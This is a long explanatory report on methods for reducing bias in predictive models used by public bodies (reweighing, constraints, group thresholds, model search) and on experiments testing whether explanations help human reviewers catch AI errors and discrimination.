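Reweighing leaves the labels alone but changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose an office has 1,000 old claims, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and officials flagged 240 in each group as incorrect. That is 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Each claim gets this weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each claim's weight is the share of claims that would have its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. For flagged claims in group A, the weight is 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.2.

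| | Claims | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| Group A, not flagged | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Group B, flagged | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |
| Group B, not flagged | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |

In the weighted data, 48% of claims in each group carry a flag. The training software counts a mistake on an unflagged claim from group B as 1.3 mistakes. An office can get a similar effect by resampling, either duplicating some cases or leaving some out.

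The weights make the data more accurate if officials found more errors in group B because they checked it more closely, but less accurate if group B really does file more incorrect claims. The formula gives the same weights in both cases, so the office has to find out which applies. Equal weighted totals also don't guarantee equal treatment, because the other inputs may still push more of one group's scores over the threshold. When Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare fraud model, the bias reappeared against different groups in a live pilot.

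### Adding a limit to the training objective

Training normally searches for the settings θ that minimise L(θ), a measure of the model's total error. A developer can add a limit on the gap between groups:

minimise L(θ), subject to |FNR(A) − FNR(B)| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of relevant cases the model misses, and ε is the largest gap in FNR the developer will accept. The software minimizes error without exceeding that gap. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, set ε at 0.0001, which allows almost no difference. A limit on the gap in false positive rates works the same way.

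Adversarial training has a similar aim and uses two models. The first predicts the outcome, and the second predicts the person's group from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model to increase the second model's errors.

These methods usually control the gap at the threshold built into training, often a score of 0.5. An office with only enough staff for 500 visits may have to use a much higher threshold, where these methods do not control the gap.

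### Setting a separate threshold for each group

Suppose a school system has 100 tutoring places, and 120 pupils in group A and 80 in group B need one. Using a single threshold for both groups, it selects 80 pupils from group A and 20 from group B, and 60% of those selected in each group need tutoring. The programme reaches 48 of the 120 pupils in group A who need it (40%) but only 12 of the 80 in group B (15%).

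The school system can raise the threshold for group A and lower it for group B, one place at a time, until the programme reaches the same share of each group. If 60% of those selected continue to need help, 60 places for group A and 40 for group B would reach 36 and 24 pupils, or 30% of each group. The programme would still help 60 pupils who need it. Apart from ties, only one split of a given number of places equalises the shares, because lowering a threshold can only increase the share reached.

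Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, applied this method over time. They trained models on one period, used the next to find how many places each group should get, and tested that split on the period after. They carried forward the number of places rather than the threshold scores because scores drift and the total number of places has to match the budget.

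### Searching for a less unequal model

Different models can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a developer whose model disadvantages a group can almost always find an equally accurate one that disadvantages it less. The developer builds many candidate models by varying the inputs, the treatment of missing data and the model's settings, then picks the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups from those whose accuracy is close to the best.

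Developers already build many candidate models to find the most accurate one, so measuring the gap between groups as well adds little work. An independent monitor of Upstart, an American lender that uses machine learning, found models that had smaller gaps and performed comparably, even though the search covered only part of the development process. Black and colleagues accept that a large reduction is not guaranteed, because a model that makes few mistakes has few errors to redistribute between groups, and nobody knows beforehand which design choices will help.

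They want American law to require this search in housing, employment and credit, because a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the means to carry it out. The proposal would not directly cover most welfare systems.

Having many equally good models limits what an explanation can show. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person. Ana's flag might depend on which model her office happened to choose, and she would not learn this even from a faithful explanation of her score.

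### A comparison on four public policy problems

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested each kind of method except changing the target. Three of their four test problems came from work with governments: mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas; housing safety inspections in San José, California; and support for pupils likely to drop out of school in El Salvador. The fourth used public data on American school projects seeking donations.

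In each case the programme could reach only a fixed number of people, buildings or projects, from 500 to 10,000. The researchers measured accuracy as precision among those selected, and bias as the ratio between two groups' true positive rates. Models built only for accuracy showed disparities of 30% to 100%.

| Method | Result on later data |
|---|---|
| Removing the protected characteristic | Smaller gap in two problems, no change in one, slightly larger gap in one |
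| Resampling the training data | Some versions helped in two problems; none produced a fair result in the other two |
| Limit in the training objective | Slightly smaller gap in three problems, clearly larger gap in one |
| Choosing among finished models | Removed the gap in the donations problem, at the cost of nearly half the precision; no improvement for housing |
| Separate thresholds | Removed most or all of the gap in all four problems, with negligible loss of precision |

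Choosing or training a separate model for each group also worked well, but probably because the models were combined using separate thresholds. On the housing dataset, which was the smallest, training fully separate models reduced precision and reversed the bias.

The search among finished models did much worse here than Black and colleagues' argument would suggest. This may be partly because Lamba and colleagues varied only the type of model and its settings, while Black and colleagues recommend varying the whole process. The two papers also set different goals, and finding a somewhat less unequal model is much easier than finding one with no gap.

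Rodolfa and colleagues found that separate thresholds changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point on the same four problems. In Johnson County, the unadjusted models reached white people in need 40% to 100% more often than Black people in need. With separate thresholds, the two rates stayed close to equal across time periods. Results varied more for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each intake.

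This is the best evidence that an office can reduce bias with little loss of accuracy, but it comes from favourable conditions. When far more people need help than a programme can serve, the office can swap one likely candidate for another and lose little accuracy. All four problems also concerned help or protection, so the researchers concentrated on the people a programme missed. In fraud detection, the harm falls mainly on honest people who are flagged. An office that wanted to equalise false positive rates would need outcomes for unflagged claims, which it often lacks. The tests also covered only the model's output, and Lamba and colleagues warn that fair recommendations may not lead to fair decisions if officials follow some and override others.

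### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons cover more methods but use standard research datasets. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, including reweighing, on 44 tasks drawn from data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. They ran each method 20 times per task. For the 32 tasks with a single protected characteristic, they also tracked the results for each group separately.

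Reweighing raised the average rate of favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered it for the advantaged group from 48.9% to 44.6%, which narrowed the gap from 14 percentage points to 6. Across all combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and the advantaged group's fell significantly in 52%.

The researchers then applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged group. Its members kept their gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable predictions was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This could suit an office that can approve slightly more people, but it would not help one with a fixed number of places. It also requires treating the groups differently.

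Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, report the accuracy cost of eight overlapping methods, averaged over four types of model. For income prediction by sex, average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.4%. For loan default by sex, it fell from 81.3% to 81.0%. The averages conceal large differences between methods:

- On the COMPAS data, a method that weakens the statistical link between race and the other data reduced the racial gap in favourable predictions from 28.7 to 8.0 percentage points. Accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 64.3%.
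- Changing the model's outputs to equalise error rates cut the racial gap in false positive rates, the subject of ProPublica's complaint, from 23.6 to 2.2 points. Accuracy fell to 60.5%.
- In the income data, a method that changes the predictions closest to the threshold cut the gap between men and women in favourable predictions from 18.1 to 3.6 points. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.6%, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 9.6 to 15.7 points.

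The last result shows that fairness measures can conflict in practice. An office that reported only the first gap could present the method as a success.

Both benchmarks split their data at random into training and test cases, so they do not show whether the gains would hold if the population changed. The four policy problems are older but give public bodies better evidence on this question.

### Whether gains last after deployment

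A mathematical result from *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows which measures are likely to hold. Suppose the base rate changes within a group, but correct and incorrect claims otherwise look the same as before. A fixed model with a fixed threshold will then keep the same error rates in that group, so equal error rates stay equal. Other measures can drift. The share of a group that the system flags is:

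share flagged = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

A model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 20% of claims from a group with a base rate of 20%. If the group's base rate rises to 30%, the model flags 25% of its claims. A system that had statistical parity would then lose it, even though the model had not changed.

In practice, the claims themselves often change too. Pombal and colleagues tested simple fixes on their bank account applications. They added artificial groups to the real data, trained on the first six months and tested on the last two. When the groups differed only in how common fraud was, leaving out group membership or equalising the fraud rates in the training data balanced the errors. When fraud was equally common in the groups but harder to distinguish from honest behaviour in one of them, equalising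 the rates could not help, and leaving out group membership widened the gap in false positive rates. An office therefore needs to know why its model is biased before it picks a remedy.

A model can also change the population it scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such effects, cites work showing that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once people respond to its use. It also describes a model of lending in which decisions meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it in the long run, for example when borrowers who cannot repay their loans end up with worse credit scores. Because the population can change after launch, fairness tests need repeating, as accuracy tests do.

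### Reducing bias in language models

A language model can make the same kind of prediction if software turns each row of data into sentences and asks for an answer. Most attempts to reduce its bias add a few solved examples to the prompt, chosen so that both groups and both outcomes appear equally often, or so that the disadvantaged group appears with favourable outcomes.

Li and colleagues compared eight bias-reduction methods that prompt a language model, here GPT-4o-mini with 16 examples per prompt, with eight conventional methods. The conventional methods left gaps between groups that were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the measure, and were 11% more accurate. On the COMPAS data, the language model without examples gave favourable predictions to one racial group 61 percentage points more often than to the other, compared with 29 points for an ordinary model with no bias reduction.

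When the researchers repeated the income tasks with stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking), the conventional methods were still fairer and more accurate on average. Training a language model on the full dataset helped considerably but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

Li and colleagues found that earlier studies probably reported better results for prompting because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and outcome. When they switched from such a set to one with natural proportions, the gap in favourable predictions between groups more than doubled. An office that commissions a test should ask for cases in the proportions its staff see.

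The models tested are no longer the latest, and few offices would ask a chatbot to score a table. They are more likely to use one to summarise files and draft recommendations, which this experiment did not cover. The résumé study by Karvonen and Marks is closer to these uses because it involved text. They identified patterns in the models' internal activity that represented race and gender. Removing these patterns reduced bias much more reliably than instructing the models not to discriminate. Only someone with access to a model's internals can do this, so a public body that rents a closed model would depend on its supplier to do it.

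Models that also read images need separate tests. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that no method was best on every dataset, and that a carefully tuned ordinary model could match or beat models trained with specialised fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to improve accuracy, often made models fairer as well. A supplier that advertises a special fairness method should therefore show that it beats well-tuned ordinary training.

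### Whether separate thresholds are lawful

Using separate thresholds for different groups is the most consistently successful method, but it also carries the most legal risk, because two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their group. American civil rights statutes prohibit disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, and European law prohibits direct discrimination. It is unsettled how courts would judge such thresholds in public services.

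European offices would also have difficulty using a separate threshold for each ethnic group. They would need to know every new claimant's ethnic origin for as long as they used the system, but the AI Act lets them use sensitive data only until they have corrected the bias.

Defenders of separate thresholds can answer that the same score does not always mean the same risk. Where a score overstates women's risk of reoffending, as COMPAS did in Florida, a higher threshold for women would treat equally risky men and women more similarly. Many useful groupings are also less sensitive than race. Of the four policy problems, only the mental health programme used race, while the others used neighbourhood income, pupils' age relative to their school year, and school poverty.

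Where the legal risk is too great, an office can change what the model predicts or search for a model with a smaller gap between groups. Both methods apply the same rule to everyone and require group data only during development and audits. The search may remove less of the gap, but these methods are the sensible places for a European benefits office to start.

### Equality through worse treatment

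An office can close a gap between groups by treating the group it treats better as badly as the other. In the two-group office described earlier, the system flagged 10% of honest people in group A and 26.7% in group B. Flagging about 133 more honest people in group A would equalise the rates without helping group B.

Some methods narrow the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods encourage this because they measure only the gap. The harm is clearest in medicine, where a cancer test could narrow the gap by missing more cancers in the group it served best.

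One proposal is to set a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. A screening programme might have to detect at least a set share of cancers in each group. A benefits office might have to keep the false positive rate at or below 10% in each group, which would protect honest people in group B without casting suspicion on more people in group A. The office would catch fewer incorrect claims unless it improved the model, and it would have to justify that reduction openly.

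Chen and colleagues found that methods for tabular data mostly transfer benefits from one group to another, whereas earlier studies of images and text had found levelling down. In the tutoring example, 12 pupils in group A who needed help lose their places to 12 in group B. This seems defensible, since the pupils who lose places had no stronger claim to them than those who gain them. That defence doesn't apply to levelling down, which an office can detect by reporting each group's rates before and after the change, as well as the gap between them.

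### The policy behind the model

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, how well fairness methods match the legal assessment of discrimination. The university's newspaper, Cursor, reported her conclusions in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. The methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring algorithm selects, but they cannot determine whether there is a good reason for the difference, which population to compare with, or what the consequences are for the rejected women.

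Weerts also criticises optimising a model under a numerical constraint. There are countless ways to select equal numbers of men and women, many of which may not achieve what the equality was meant to achieve. An employer could meet the target by choosing the women at random. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that an audit that starts after an institution has set the objective can lend authority to an unfair policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

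As the hospital study shows, changing what a model predicts can address part of this criticism, because it makes an institution reconsider what its programme is for. But no adjustment to a model would have made the Dutch childcare rules less harsh. Even with equal error rates across groups, families penalised for a missing signature would have faced the same harsh penalty.

Weerts thinks such systems could work in some cases if officials build them properly, with legal experts, domain experts and data scientists on the same team. She doubts that they are always the most efficient use of money, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. Prevention might also be better for honest mistakes. For example, an application form that warned Ana about a missing payslip could resolve the problem before anyone scored her claim.

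## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

Even a readable model with reduced bias will wrongly flag some cases, and the law relies on reviewers to notice. In the standard experiment on whether explanations help them, one group decides alone, a second sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Researchers isolate the explanation's effect by comparing the third group with the second. They also need to count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

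### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

Suppose reviewers in an invented office receive advice on 100 files, and the advice is right on 80 of them.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

With the explanation, reviewers make two more correct decisions, so a study that reported only accuracy would call it an improvement. But they catch 4 errors instead of 10. The general relationship is:

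change in accuracy = a × (change in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − a) × (change in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here a is the share of advice that is right. If an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more willing to accept all advice, right or wrong, accuracy rises by 6 points when a is 0.8, even though nobody judges the advice any better. In the confusion matrix example, where only half the flags were correct, accuracy on flagged files would not change, but a larger number of honest people would lose money.

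*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in many early studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because people would have done even better by accepting every suggestion, their improvement does not show that they evaluated the AI's advice.

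*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging people by whether the advice they followed turned out to be right. An AI might give the same advice about two loan applicants with identical files, and then one defaults while the other repays. Following the advice would count as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people defer to the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right. That is a fairer way to judge a single decision. The objection matters less for experiments that compare groups, because unpredictable cases affect every group. If people who see explanations accept more wrong advice than people who see the same advice without them, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason.

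### Early experiments and pooled estimates

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) used the standard design with 300 online workers. Each worker predicted either whether 50 defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend or whether 50 people in census data had high incomes. The explanation was a short if-then rule listing the facts about a person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction.

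On the income task, advice made people more accurate, and adding explanations made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time, and neither advice nor explanations improved on this significantly. Participants followed correct advice somewhat more often than wrong advice, but explanations did not make them better at telling the two apart. Of the 200 people who received advice, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, ten without explanations and four with them. Without a group that received advice but no explanations, the researchers might have credited the explanations for the improvement on the income task.

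Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that accepting every AI answer would not be the best strategy. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave written arguments for the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which is its estimate of how likely the answer was to be right.

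On every task, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, this pattern was weaker when the software also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict, presumably because people then considered the alternative.

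Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also find little benefit. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes one that covered 44 experiments from nine papers. People performed better with AI advice that came with explanations than with no help, but not significantly better than with the advice alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 effect sizes from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two did alone. The combination helped when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when they were worse.

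Neither estimate shows whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately, accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice, which matters most for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues' figure measures the effect of combining people with AI, not the effect of adding explanations. The other meta-analysis isolates explanations but pools overall performance. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice, as Bansal and colleagues found. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found only 22. The interventions tested, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

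### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments often use explanations written by language models, which are much easier to read than a list of weighted inputs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. The students first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the output.

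| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made the students more confident without making them more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they gave the correct answer 33.7% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, an office that surveyed its reviewers about a new explanation screen could get encouraging answers even if the screen did not help them catch more errors.

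A larger experiment tested whether persuasive wording makes a difference. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to predict people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older language model. Three-quarters also read its explanation, which the researchers had prompted it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

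Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive version, and it tapered off for the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the additional reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. The neutral result is the most worrying for a public body because a supplier could increase over-reliance without trying to persuade anyone. The researchers also generated explanations with newer models and, after comparing the texts, did not expect them to produce very different results.

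One reason for such results may be that people barely read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out, so the university could offer them help. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how important each input was, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or text. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of the participants who encountered it did not follow it. All of them had already chosen the right answer and the AI had agreed, so they had little reason to read the explanation.

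The 283 participants in the analysis spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice. A reviewer who already suspects Ana might skim the explanation of her score in the same way. When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations persuaded people with no previous experience of AI but gave them almost no help in recognising errors. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. People with AI experience were harder to mislead with text, but they also rejected correct suggestions about half the time.

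### Explanations that make checking easier

In some experiments, explanations have reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the advice. If checking an explanation takes as much work as the task, many people will not bother. They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits from a maze was correct.

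The simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

- *Difficulty of the task.* A highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers.
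- *Difficulty of the explanation.* A written list of directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation.
- *Visibility of the error.* When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.
- *Reward.* People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The last experiment measured the monetary value people placed on the explanations. People valued an explanation more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

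Fok and Weld generalise this into a theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare such verifiable answers to mathematical problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable biography, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to finish the review, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

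Most explanations of risk scores are like the highlighted praise. A feature attribution shows what moved the score, but not whether the score is right. It reassures the reviewer when the AI is wrong for a reason that looks sensible, and it may lead the reviewer to reject a correct answer when the AI is right for a bad reason. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it helps the reviewer verify the answer. An inaccurate account of the model would be useful if it happened to direct a reviewer to the decisive document, whereas a faithful list of hundreds of weights would not.

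Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results to support the theory. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either did alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but there people did equally well without explanations. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, and some of their judgments are open to dispute. For example, they count a trivia experiment among the five successes. Bansal and colleagues, a team that included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among the experiments where the AI would have done better alone.

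The theory usefully distinguishes public decisions by how much a reviewer can verify. If Ana's reviewer learns that a missing payslip raised her score, the reviewer can check the file to see whether it is missing. If the reason is her distance from the childcare centre, a map can remove the suspicion but cannot confirm her claim, which might still contain a mistake about her hours. A reviewer cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend or a child will enter foster care, because these outcomes depend partly on future events.

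### Other tests of the verifiability theory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on professionals. At a Siemens factory, workers checked photographs of electronic products for defects, making 9,600 assessments. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to it.

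| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on cases without one. Heatmaps raised it for both factory workers and radiologists, but only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's errors. The radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's errors, and their accuracy rose because they followed more of its correct advice. The drop in overruled errors may partly be chance, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists notice mistakes.

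This fits the theory well. The factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on a photograph of a faultless product. The heatmap showed radiologists where to look, but they still had to judge whether the shadow there was a lesion.

In their experiment with logic questions, Cohen and colleagues also found good evidence that explanations help. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, chosen so that the AI (ChatGPT-5) was right on six and wrong on four.

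| | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and their accuracy exceeded the AI's 60%. Readers can check the steps of a written argument against the question. Even so, these students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The same researchers gave visual puzzles to another 100 students. The group with language-model explanations corrected the fewest errors, 16.2%, although the differences between types of support were not statistically significant. These students had to translate sentences back into shapes,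 much like participants who had to trace written directions through a maze.

The expert explanations are harder to account for. Cohen and colleagues took them from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations had done no better than a confidence figure. Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in that task as not allowing verification. But the language model's explanations were also written arguments about LSAT questions, and they worked much better, so the type of explanation does not determine whether people can use it to check an answer. Unless researchers measure the effort of checking in advance, the theory can fit almost any result afterwards. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately varying the effort, but they also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a model that has learned from biased labels gives no such sign of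 its errors.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

Easy checking may not be enough if people do not act on what they see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a grade of 5 out of 10 for a student exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the proper grade was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. The experiment tested the effect of this label, and no teacher received an explanation of the grade.

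The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the correct one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| | Average error, grade labelled human | Average error, grade labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Grade too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between teachers, the error was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label than under the human label when the grade was too harsh. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings of the grader are consistent with this, but they are only suggestive because teachers gave them after choosing a grade. If the same tendency exists in benefits offices,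 it would hurt people like Ana, since a fraud flag is a harsh recommendation.

The errors that remained under both labels are at least as important as the difference between the labels. Even with the correct answers marked, teachers on average removed only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one. Some may have thought that a grade should reflect more than a count of correct answers, and the teachers had little incentive to be careful, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Still, the result is a problem for any requirement that assumes people can review a decision effectively as long as they have the relevant information.

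The AI label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups and other teachers were uncertain, so they are not a sound basis for choosing reviewers. But the results do not support the assumption that staff who know more about technology will oversee it better.

### Experiments with public officials

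*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) also varied the source of advice without testing explanations. Its three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, compared how closely people followed a prediction from an algorithm and an equivalent one from a human expert, and found no evidence that they followed the algorithm more closely. The study also examined discrimination, by testing whether people follow advice selectively when it matches a stereotype.

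This result does not necessarily contradict the Greek experiment, because the tasks differed and the Greek teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was harsh. Timing may also matter, since the Dutch civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair, when they had unusually good reason to be wary of algorithms. Equal trust in an algorithm and a human expert also does not mean that people catch the errors of either, because a reviewer who approved everything from both would show no preference for the algorithm.

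In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, some with explanations and some without. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This is only indirect evidence about catching errors, because a recommendation can match an officer's judgment and still be wrong. It suggests that officers may resist a recommendation that conflicts with their experience but will probably follow one that confirms a mistaken suspicion, with or without an explanation.

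Professionals can also give advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions and found no average improvement in their performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Greater trust could have reduced this under-reliance but would not have helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

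### What online tasks leave out about caseworkers

Twenty of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices. Online participants typically judge a stranger from only a short table of facts, whereas a caseworker can read the file, telephone an employer or ask the claimant for a document. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but not when given the AI's predictions. Online tasks may therefore underestimate how many errors officials can catch, and they provide little evidence on whether an explanation would prompt an official to seek such information.

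Other differences could make officials worse than participants at catching errors. Alufaisan et al. and Marusich et al. told participants after every decision whether they had been right, so people could learn when to distrust the AI. A caseworker who wrongly cuts a benefit may never find out, especially if the claimant does not object. Experiments also often include many wrong AI answers, and they last about 20 minutes, which is too short to show how an official's attention changes after years of using the same system on thousands of files.

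Real decisions also have different consequences from those in experiments. Participants in the maze experiments became more careful when a correct answer was worth 50 cents, so people with real responsibility might be more careful still. But an official's incentives may favour one kind of mistake. A manager might blame the official for clearing a claim that later proves fraudulent, while accepting a wrong flag harms the claimant. Lay participants may not distinguish between these mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) raises this possibility about its own medical task, noting that physicians normally treat false positives and false negatives as having different consequences.

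Professional training does not necessarily help people catch a system's errors. The trade publication DHInsights reports experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors seemed no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay participants had been in an earlier study. In one experiment, the doctors did not notice that a treatment was useless, even though patients recovered just as often without it.

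## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch discrimination

A reviewer can often catch a wrong flag from a single fact in a file, but discrimination is usually a pattern across many files, which reviewers see one at a time. In the earlier example of the two-group office, a reviewer who judged every flagged file correctly and tallied the results by group would still find no disparity, because it appears only when flagged claims are compared with unflagged ones.

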